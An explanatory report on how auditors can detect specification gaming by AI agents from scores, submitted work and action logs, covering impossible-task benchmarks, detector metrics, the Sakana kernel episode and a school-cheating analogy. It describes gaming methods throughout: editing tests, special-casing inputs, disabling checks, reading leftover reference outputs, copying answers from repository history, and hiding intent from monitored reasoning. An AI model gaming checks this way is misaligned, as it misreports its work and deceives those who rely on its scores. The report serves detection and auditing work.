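# Detecting Specification Gaming from Outcomes and Actions, Without the Model's Reasoning

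## What specification gaming is and what an outside auditor can see

Specification gaming is behaviour in which an AI system earns a good score in a way that the task's author did not intend or had explicitly forbidden. Researchers also call it reward hacking, and organisations that test AI models often call it cheating. The problem is older than language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes two early cases. In one, a simulated boat circled to collect power-ups and never finished its race. In the other, a digital claw hovered in front of a ball, which fooled the person judging the attempt into thinking it had grabbed the ball.

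Most current cases involve agents, which are language models with tools for running commands, editing files or searching the web. The harness is the software that supplies the tools, files and instructions. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, and the grader is the program, usually a set of tests, that decides whether the run passed. An agent games a task by exploiting a loophole, which is a flaw in the task, the grader or the environment that lets a run pass without the intended work.

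Specification gaming can make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted detected cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted detected cheating as success, and 71 hours when it discarded the cheating attempts. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

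A developer that suspects gaming can read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning. People outside the company usually get a summary of that text or nothing, so they have to rely on the agent's actions and scores.

### A test that the agent can edit

Suppose a code repository contains a function called `median`, which should return the middle value of a list, or the average of the two middle values when the list has an even length. A bug makes the function return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], so a test in the repository that expects 2.5 fails. An agent is told to fix `median` so that the tests pass, and it can edit every file.

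An honest agent repairs the function, while a gaming agent changes 2.5 to 3 in the test file, runs the tests and reports the bug as fixed. The grader runs whatever test file is in the repository, so it records a pass.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reproduces a code change in which an agent gamed its specification during one of the company's training experiments. The agent deleted a check that a counter equalled zero and left a comment about adjusting the expectation, followed by a statement that does nothing.

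### Where gaming stops

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines a gamed action as one that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly on the evaluation function. Both conditions matter for distinguishing gaming from similar behaviours. The paper adds that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploit of an evaluation.

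An agent that fails honestly usually doesn't get a high score. If it rewrites `median` and the function returns 2 when the test expects 2.5, it has simply failed. Honest failure is harder to distinguish from gaming when the function returns 2.5 for the tested list but gives wrong answers for unsorted lists, which no test covers. That agent gets a good score with bad code, but it attempted the task as intended and made a mistake. If the function instead checks whether its input is exactly [1, 2, 3, 4] and, if so, returns 2.5, the agent has gamed the test. Careful reviewers will disagree about functions that fall between these two cases.

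Memorised benchmark answers also inflate scores. A model whose training data included the corrected `median` may reproduce it from memory, and the score then overstates what the model can do with unfamiliar code. In that case the benchmark leaked before the run began, and the model did nothing during the run to bypass the task. By contrast, Hamin and Edelman, writing in late 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), count it as cheating when a model looks up the answer during the run, which they call "solution contamination", or exploits the scoring system, which they call "grader gaming". Their search of CAISI's past evaluation logs found both kinds on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Agents succeeded by consulting newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of logs and by disabling the tests' checks in at least 0.2%. On an internal security benchmark,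 agents succeeded in 4.8% of logs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting a particular vulnerability as intended.

Specification gaming raises an agent's score, while deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, lowers it. For example, an agent might be able to repair `median` but choose to leave it broken. Searching for suspiciously good results will not detect sandbagging, so auditors need other methods for it.

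None of this requires a claim about motive. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also applies the label without implying deception. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes experiments in which models often acknowledged the action and said it was allowed, possibly out of genuine misunderstanding. Such a definition suits an auditor who cannot read the model's reasoning, because the auditor can apply it from the actions and the task alone.

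This definition depends heavily on the task author's intent, which authors often leave partly unwritten. Nobody told the agent in the `median` example not to touch the tests, but under CAISI's definition that does not matter. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment and using strategies that the task disallows, so whether the agent gamed the specification depends on whether an editable test counts as a bug. Organisations also differ in what they count. AISI reports attempts to cheat, whereas Hamin and Edelman report solutions that succeeded because of cheating, so one rate is a poor guide to the other.

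### Four levels of access

How much an auditor can find out depends first on what the auditor holds.

| Access | What the auditor has | Methods it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | A pass or fail for each task, or just a total | Comparing scores with what honest work could produce; impossible tasks; agents that do no work |
| Scores and submitted work | Also the files that the agent handed in | Held-out tests; comparing test files before and after; reading the code |
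| Action logs | Also the record of commands, file edits, tool calls and their outputs | Searching for known signs of gaming; action-only monitors |
| Control of the environment | Also the power to change the task's surroundings and rerun it | Counterfactual probes |

An auditor who sees only scores can't distinguish the gamed `median` run from any other pass. If the auditor can choose the tasks, they can still detect gaming by adding an impossible task, one whose tests contradict its instructions. For example, if a test requires the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] to be 7, an agent can pass only by breaking the instructions. The auditor can also check the grader by submitting an agent that does no work. If that agent passes, the grader has a loophole.

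In the `median` case, the submitted files would be enough to show the gaming, because the agent changed a line in the test file without changing the function. Even if the agent submitted only the function, the auditor could run held-out tests, which the agent never saw, and find that the function returns 3 instead of 2.5.

Submitted work is much less useful for catching an agent that found the corrected function online and pasted it in, because the code is correct and only the action log contains the search. Auditors can read such logs by hand, search them for keywords, or give them to a monitor, a program (usually another language model) that reads runs and flags suspected gaming. An action-only monitor gets the log and the final output but none of the agent's reasoning.

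An auditor who controls the environment can also make the test file read-only and run the agent again. This is a counterfactual probe, a rerun with one feature changed to see whether the earlier success depended on that feature.

The levels do not always build on one another. Someone studying published logs has the third level but not the fourth. A customer who builds an agent on a developer's programming interface (API) often has all four, because the model only requests tool calls, and the customer's own software runs them and returns the results. Such a customer can log every action in full but may still have no access to the reasoning behind it.

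### What developers show of the reasoning

As of late 2026, the three largest US developers all withhold the raw reasoning text from ordinary API customers. OpenAI states in its current documentation, which covers models up to GPT-6.2 Astra, that it does not expose raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary, though some must verify their organisation first for the latest models. The API also returns reasoning in encrypted or otherwise opaque form. Customers cannot read it, but they can pass it back so that the model can continue its work.

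Anthropic's customers are in much the same position. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought, and on Claude 5 and later models the reasoning field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, which a different model writes. Several recent models may refuse prompts that try to elicit their reasoning in the answer. Customers had more access in 2025, when Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning and that customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models should contact the sales team.

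Google also provides only summaries of the reasoning of its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and only on request. Like OpenAI, it reports how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) the hidden reasoning used. An auditor can learn the length of the reasoning from this count, but not its content.

A summary of the model's reasoning is better than nothing, but it is poor evidence for detecting specification gaming. It leaves out detail, and an auditor cannot check whether it omitted the one sentence about the test file.

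AI companies hide their models' reasoning in large part because they fear that others will copy the models. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and written-out reasoning makes good training material. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese lab DeepSeek of asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, and another Chinese lab, Moonshot, of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic's documentation gives "preventing misuse" as a purpose of its reasoning summaries. OpenAI's documentation lists safeguards against distillation as one reason the company restricts where customers can reuse reasoning, even when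 it is encrypted.

Developers also have an older argument for hiding a model's reasoning, based on safety. When OpenAI introduced its o1 models in 2024, it gave the reasons that Willison quotes in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. Reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the developer has not trained the model to make it presentable, and developers would rather not show customers unpresentable reasoning. OpenAI's 2025 experiments supported the claim that such training makes monitoring less useful. Penalising a model for reasoning about hacks reduced its cheating somewhat, but the model kept cheating and learned to leave its intent out of the text. The company recommended leaving the reasoning unrestricted and showing users a summary, if anything. This protects the developer's ability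 to monitor the reasoning but prevents everyone else from monitoring it.

Official evaluators get more access to models' reasoning than customers do, though not consistently. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating. It could quote the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also received that model's raw chain of thought, under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. Developers decide whether to grant this kind of access for each model. Even evaluators who have it may not be able to tell from the reasoning whether a model cheated, since AISI found that models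 often did not mention their cheating there.

### Measuring a detector

Any method for spotting gamed runs, from a keyword search to a monitor, makes two kinds of error. Take an invented sample of 1,000 runs, of which 100 are gamed:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of gamed runs that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest runs that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the true share of runs that are gamed, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Of the 125 flagged runs, 80 were gamed (64%), and that share would drop if gaming were rarer, even with the same detector.

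Many detectors produce a suspicion score, and the user picks the threshold above which a run is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more gamed runs but also flags more honest ones. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random gamed run scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose two gamed runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest runs score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The gamed run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one gamed and one honest run, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But an auditor who cannot accept any false accusations must set the threshold at 0.6 or higher, which catches at most one of the two gamed runs.

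### Why ground truth is scarce

All these figures except the raw number of flags require ground truth, meaning knowledge of which runs are gamed, and obtaining it takes a lot of work. OpenAI called it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. The work increases when gaming is rare. At the 0.2% rate that Hamin and Edelman report for disabled checks, a reviewer would have to go through about 25,000 logs to find 50 examples. Asking the model cannot replace this review, because the models in AISI's experiments did not consistently admit to cheating and described cheating as wrong less than half the time.

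One way around this is to build tasks in which gaming can be identified from the output. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set programming problems with one incorrect test, so any submission that passes every test has gamed the task. In another of their settings, the agent must answer a list of questions, one of which is an empty file, and an agent that invents an answer without mentioning that the file is empty has gamed the task. This design provides labels without extra work but makes the tasks less realistic, and the researchers concede that easy exploits may not reveal the more complex ones that frontier models are capable of.

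Even a test built to detect gaming cannot always label individual runs. In the same suite, a customer-service model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the suite measures gaming by how much more often the model withholds the link from hostile customers than from friendly ones. This gives a rate for the model but cannot identify any single conversation as gamed, because the model may simply have forgotten the link.

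The alternative is to label real runs as well as possible. AISI checked its monitor against cheating examples that staff had identified by hand, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Reviewers and detectors both find conspicuous cases most easily, so recall measured on hand-picked examples will tend to be too high for gaming in general. If a monitor that reads the chain of thought supplies the labels instead, the sample is still biased, but toward runs in which the model wrote down what it was doing.

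## Scores that honest work is unlikely to produce

An auditor who has only scores cannot inspect the work behind them and usually has no labelled runs to compare them with. The scores can still be evidence of specification gaming, because an honest agent could not earn some scores and would need improbable luck to earn others.

### Hard limits

Physical limits are easiest to apply when the task is to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU can perform only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, so every computation has a minimum running time, which engineers call its "speed of light".

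*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, estimates the minimum time needed to multiply two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns. The lab maintains KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 kernel-writing tasks. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³). Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes and takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the minimum is 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.05 milliseconds, either it did not multiply the matrices or the time was measured incorrectly. The estimate assumes perfect use of the chip, so even a time close to the minimum is suspicious.

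Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia automated this check for 59 KernelBench tasks in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). They flag any kernel that runs more than 10% faster than the minimum. They found that leaving in gamed kernels would have inflated the reported speed-ups by up to 1.9 times. Their filter also included a language model that reviewed the code, so we can't tell from that figure how much the time limit would have caught by itself.

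The minimum also depends on assumptions about what counts as honest work. A kernel that uses 16-bit arithmetic can legitimately beat a limit calculated for 32-bit arithmetic, so Hari and colleagues use the 16-bit limit. In one KernelBench task the operations cancel out, so the correct output is zero for every input. Models often submitted kernels that skipped the calculation and wrote zeros. The researchers concede that one could call this a valid optimisation, though not the one they wanted, and they dropped the task.

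Honest programmers also get impossible results. *The kernels that were there*, a post on the blog kyrieblunders, describes a hand-written kernel that seemed to run in 2.5 microseconds, which would have required about 50 times the chip's memory speed. The blogger's timing method was wrong. An impossible score proves that something is wrong with the measurement, but an auditor still has to find out whether the agent caused it.

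Speed-ups are weaker evidence than running times, because a speed-up also depends on how slow the original program was. Multiplying a diagonal matrix by a second matrix, for example, only requires multiplying each row of the second matrix by one number. If the original program builds the full diagonal matrix and uses ordinary matrix multiplication, it does thousands of times more arithmetic than necessary on a large input, so an honest replacement might well be 50 times faster. An auditor who receives only speed-ups should ask for the running times.

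Some tests without a physical limit still have a ceiling on honest scores. If the answer key of a 200-question benchmark is wrong on 10 questions, a model that answers every question correctly scores 190. A model that scores 200 has probably seen the key, either during the run or in training. Random grading errors have a similar effect. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, a flawless agent has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tasks out of 100. Real benchmarks can be much worse. According to the blog moogician, OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited. However, only tests that reject correct work create a ceiling, and an auditor has to know roughly how many there are to estimate it.

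### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a system of language models that wrote GPU kernels and improved them over many rounds. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) compares the system's kernels with those of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on all 250 KernelBench tasks. It reports that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks, and that a few operations ran 50 or more times faster. The team also released over 17,000 kernels, which it described as verified. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025) quotes a bolder claim from the company that speed-ups were "as high as 10—100x".

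The paper is dated 20 February. By 24 February, Clark's newsletter had reported that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system was cheating. Sakana confirmed this in a statement that the technology site Hackster added to its article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases, as well as other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and said it had closed many of the loopholes.

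The Scaling Intelligence Lab lists a common hack that fits the company's description. The grader runs the reference program before the submitted kernel, so a kernel that computes nothing can receive memory that still holds the reference program's answer. The grader then reads the correct answer there and passes the kernel, which took almost no time to run.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a much lower estimate. In a Nikkei Asia headline listed in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, he says preliminary results put the improvement closer to 10% to 100%, a speed-up of 1.1 to 2 times. The company's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), followed in September. It reports that a newer version of the system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 times on 200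 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when tasks with loopholes were excluded. Some of the cheating kernels had shown fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. These figures do not directly correct the ones from February, because the system and the models in it had changed.

A few fake results can produce a gap of that size. If 196 tasks have a speed-up of 1.5 and four have a speed-up of 80, the average is 3.07, while the median stays at 1.5. This is why the median in Sakana's first paper looked plausible and only the extreme values looked odd. Those values were a good reason to check, particularly since METR had reported earlier that month that about 40 KernelBench tasks were defective. But someone had to read the kernels to show that the system had cheated, which was possible only because Sakana had published them.

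### Comparing results with a difficulty curve

Most benchmarks have no speed of light, so an auditor has to estimate how likely a score would be for an honest agent. One way is to fit a curve that relates the probability of passing a task to its difficulty, often measured by how long a skilled person needs. A common choice is the logistic curve, which can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −b × log₂(t / h)

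Here p is the probability of passing, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it passes half the time. b sets how steeply performance falls each time the length doubles.

Take an imaginary model with a time horizon of one hour and a b of 0.6. An eight-hour task is three doublings longer than the horizon, so the right-hand side is −1.8 and p is 14.2%. On 20 such tasks the model should pass about three (20 × 0.142 = 2.84). Suppose it passes nine. If the tasks are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of nine or more passes:

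P(9 or more) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.142ᵏ × 0.858²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 20, ≈ 0.0009

If the curve is right, an honest model would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of doing this well. This is not the same as the chance that the model was honest.

The figure depends heavily on the tasks being independent, and benchmark tasks often are not. Several may use the same codebase or need the same trick, so a model that can do one can do the others. Suppose the 20 tasks come in ten pairs, and the model always passes both tasks in a pair or neither. Reaching nine passes then requires five successful pairs, and the probability rises to about 0.008. With five groups of four, three successful groups are enough, and the probability is about 0.023, roughly 26 times the original figure. Real tasks are rarely this closely related, but an auditor who ignores the dependence between them will overestimate how unlikely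 the score is.

Looking at many models has a similar effect. If an auditor checks 100 honest models on 20 independent tasks each, the chance that at least one passes nine or more is about 8%. With the groups of four, it is about 90%. The usual correction divides the threshold for suspicion by the number of comparisons. For 100 models, an auditor who normally acts on a probability below 0.05 should require one below 0.0005, so nine passes would no longer be enough to act on. The calculation is invalid if the auditor picks the 20 tasks after noticing that the model did well on them.

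A bigger problem is that the curve may describe an older model. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table shows how this growth affects the example if the auditor uses an earlier model's curve and b has not changed.

| Age of the curve | True time horizon | True chance of passing each task | Expected passes out of 20 | Chance of 9 or more |
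|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 hour | 14.2% | 2.8 | 0.0009 |
| 3.6 months | 2 hours | 23.1% | 4.6 | 0.026 |
| 7.2 months | 4 hours | 35.4% | 7.1 | 0.25 |
| 10.8 months | 8 hours | 50% | 10 | 0.75 |

An auditor using a curve less than a year old could therefore mistake an ordinary result for a 1-in-1,100 event. Any sudden improvement in training would cause the same mistake, even with a recent curve.

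It is safer to fit the curve to the same model's results on other tasks, preferably ones that are hard to game, and then extend it to the tasks in question. A general improvement would raise the results on both sets, whereas a loophole in the long tasks would raise only the results on those. But if the model also games the short tasks, its curve will be too high and will hide the gaming on the long ones. The wide spread of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how far gaming can move a curve. A model may also be better at long tasks than its results on short ones suggest, since its performance doesn't have to follow a logistic curve.

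### Patterns in individual answers

Scores for individual tasks contain more information than a total. A model that passes hard tasks while failing easy ones may have had access to some of the answers. The auditor should judge difficulty from the results of other models, because tasks that take people a long time are not always hard for models. Honest models also have uneven abilities, so one with unusual training data may show the same pattern without having had access to any answers.

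If the auditor can see the answers as well as the scores, it is worth checking whether different models gave the same unusual answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 48 but the answer key says 84. If several models answer 84, they may have had access to the key. Agreement between runs of a single model is much weaker evidence, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Unusually short runs can also be suspicious, because finding an existing answer takes fewer steps than working one out. An auditor can often get a run's duration or token count without seeing any reasoning. A run that passes an eight-hour task after two commands deserves attention, but the model may have remembered the solution from training or noticed a legitimate shortcut.

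### How Chicago caught cheating teachers

Cheating on school tests is a well-studied precedent, and researchers have checked whether their suspicions were right. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators who had tampered with standardised tests in Chicago's public schools. They had the answers of every pupil tested from 1993 to 2000, from more than 40,000 classes (counting each year's class separately), but they could not look for erasures because they did not have the answer sheets.

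Their method combined two kinds of evidence. If a teacher changes answers, the class's scores should jump that year and then rise very little, or fall, the next year, because the pupils did not learn anything extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class's gains from 0 to 1 and calculated

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 50th percentile in both years scores 0.5. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores about 1.7 out of a maximum of 2.

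They also measured four suspicious patterns in the answers: blocks of identical answers, strong overall similarity between pupils' answers, similarity concentrated in a few questions, and pupils getting hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

Neither large score gains nor suspicious answers were convincing evidence alone, since a good teacher can produce a large gain and some odd answers arise by chance. In most classes the two were nearly unrelated, but large swings in scores suddenly became common among the classes with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classes to estimate how many classes would have shown both signs without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating occurred in 4–5% of classes a year, and the estimate stayed between 3.4% and 5.6% when they changed the cut-offs.

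In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test the method, as they report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002). Three to four weeks after the original exam, 117 classes took a different version. This time specially trained central office staff ran the exam and guarded the answer sheets. The researchers had selected suspicious classes using only that year's gains and answers, because the next year's scores did not exist yet. They also included two groups of classes they did not suspect. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale in the table.

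| Classes | Number | Reading gain before the retest | Change on reading retest | Change on maths retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tips | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | Included at left |

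The result is persuasive because the 17 classes with large gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all of their gains on the retest. Scores in the classes suspected of cheating might have fallen for reasons other than cheating. Any group chosen for its high scores tends to do worse the second time, because some of its members were lucky, and pupils might have tried less hard on a retest that did not count. But both effects would have lowered scores in the 17 classes too. An auditor who reruns an AI model because of a surprising score needs a similar control, such as another model with a high score and no other sign of gaming.

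The retest also showed which answer patterns best predicted a loss of points. Classes in the top 1% for getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong lost about 10 points more than other classes, after accounting for the other three measures. The extra loss was about 5 points for overall similarity and only about 3 for identical blocks, the most visually striking pattern. Similarity concentrated in a few questions predicted almost no extra loss. Most of the retested classes were already under suspicion, so these figures might not hold for ordinary ones.

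An auditor with thousands of AI runs could adapt the approach by looking for surprising scores that coincide with some other oddity. This works only if honest skill does not produce both. Short runs would be a poor second signal because a better model may be both faster and more successful. In Chicago, about a thousand classes in each grade also took the same test every year, an advantage that AI auditors often lack.

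### Gaming that leaves ordinary scores

Jacob and Levitt's method missed much of the cheating they simulated by altering pupils' answers in their data. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method flagged the class only 4% of the time. When they corrected six consecutive answers for half the class, it did so just under 60% of the time, but this fell to 34% if the corrections were spread over different questions. It reliably caught only extreme cases, such as six corrected answers for every pupil. Scores vary so much from year to year that a weak class still looks normal after some cheating. The method was much better at avoiding false positives. When they simulated a good teacher who had raised half the class by six questions, it flagged the class 2% of the time.

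Gaming by AI systems can be just as hard to notice. moogician gives the example of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. Researchers found from the record of the model's actions that in 24.4% of its runs it had looked through the repository's history to copy the answer. The corrected score was 76.2%, and a difference of about five points would not stand out among the scores of competing models.

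For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), staff looked for gamed runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, by reading the runs with anomalously high scores. On runs by an older Claude model, they compared this method with a language model that monitored the agent's output. Both methods found the same two gamed runs, the monitor alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. High scores therefore exposed three of the five known cases, but the sample is too small for a reliable detection rate, and both methods may have missed others. METR says both methods have a very high false-positive rate, so its staff review every flagged run by hand.

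The approach did not work on HCAST, another of METR's task sets, because its scores cannot exceed 1 and many of its tasks are pass or fail. On RE-Bench, high scores led METR to only a small share of the gaming attempts. When staff read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming, they discovered far more attempts, many of which had failed and so had not raised the score. METR later used anomalous scores, keyword searches and other methods to find runs for a labelled dataset, and it warns that the dataset cannot show how common gaming is.

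Chicago's officials treated surprising scores as a reason to investigate. They retested the suspicious classes, selected the 29 whose scores fell most, and then examined erasures and visited schools before deciding whom to discipline. Similarly, a surprising AI score is a good reason for an auditor to ask for the submitted work or test the model on new tasks, but it does not on its own justify reporting that the model cheated.

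## Impossible tasks and agents that do no work

An auditor who uses impossible tasks or agents that do no work also needs only scores, but doesn't have to estimate how likely an honest agent would be to earn a given result. A pass on an impossible task is evidence of gaming, and a pass by an agent that does no work is evidence of a loophole in the grader.

### How to make a task impossible

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by making impossible versions of two existing coding benchmarks. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests and left the task descriptions alone. A one-off change replaces the expected result of a single test. In the `median` example, the test for [1, 2, 3, 4] would require 7 instead of 2.5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the same input would have to produce both 2.5 and 7.

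The agents could read and edit the tests. For their main results, Zhong and colleagues told the agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if the tests contradicted the description. An honest agent would fail every task, so the researchers use the pass rate as the "cheating rate".

A language model altering tests can make changes that don't work as intended, such as ones that still accept correct code. For the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran each altered set of tests on two submissions. The first was the original patch, the correct fix that comes with the benchmark, which would pass only if the altered tests did not contradict correct behaviour. The second was an empty patch, which leaves the code unchanged and would pass only if an agent could pass without doing anything. Removing every task that either submission passed eliminated 8.8% of the one-off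 changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. After also removing tasks whose original patches failed in the researchers' environment, 349 tasks remained, each in both versions.

Another 103 tasks, also in both versions, come from the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained programming problems. The researchers did not check the changes to these tasks because there were no standard solutions to run. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, later found that four of these tasks had test files that could not run. An agent that edits a broken test file may only be repairing it.

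Even the SWE-bench check shows only that one correct solution fails the altered tests. If the task description is vague, another legitimate solution might pass.

### How often models pass

In 2025 GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench tasks (2.9%). To pass the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but also wrote code that recognised a particular test, gave different results on successive calls, or redefined when two values count as equal.

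Those models are now well out of date. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 90 one-off tasks (43%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 90 (5.6%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 60 (3.3%). None passed a conflicting task. Sonnet is the middle of the three in capability, so gaming did not steadily rise or fall with capability. Bobadilla and colleagues tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on the same benchmark. They counted 49 gamed runs out of 400, with rates of 21% on one-off tasks and 4% on conflicting ones.

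Anthropic tests its models on its own impossible tasks and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany them. The rates below come from *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, and from the technology site All Things How. Anthropic ran the tasks with and without a prompt that discourages hacking.

| Model | Coding, no such prompt | Coding, with prompt | Computer use, neutral prompt | Computer use, with prompt |
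|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |

Every coding rate in the table is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit 40 runs per cell. If the samples were that small, the difference between 45% and 37.5% would be three runs and could easily be chance. The rates are also hard to compare with anyone else's. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic had not disclosed how it built or scored its impossible tasks, and Anthropic (2025) corrected the numbers it first published for Claude Opus 4.

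### What changes the rate

Small changes to the instructions can greatly affect the pass rate, as these results show. The results for GPT-5, o3 and Opus 4.1 are from Zhong and colleagues, and those for Sonnet 5.5 are from Ghosh.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
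| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | Conflicting SWE-bench | Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Conflicting SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Notice that an AI will review the session | One-off LiveCodeBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| "This session is recorded." | One-off LiveCodeBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
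| Instruction not to special-case tests | One-off LiveCodeBench | Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 60 | 1 of 60 |

The loosest LiveCodeBench prompt instructed the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. No agent can do both on an impossible task, so a pass under that prompt is weak evidence of gaming. But GPT-5 and o3 still passed more than 85% of the conflicting tasks when the prompt left out the instruction to pass the tests, so the contradictory instructions cannot explain most of the passes.

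No single remedy worked everywhere. The strictest prompt nearly eliminated passes by GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, but o3's pass rate was still 33%. The option to stop had much less effect on Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. In Ghosh's experiments, a plain rule against special-casing worked better than a warning about an AI reviewer. The rule did not noticeably reduce Sonnet's success on the ordinary versions of the tasks, but there were only 30 of these, so Ghosh could have detected only a large drop.

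When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents, the pass rate on impossible SWE-bench tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on the original benchmark. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without lowering performance on the original benchmark, but agents could still write code that recognised a particular test. Giving agents several attempts, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average pass rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%.

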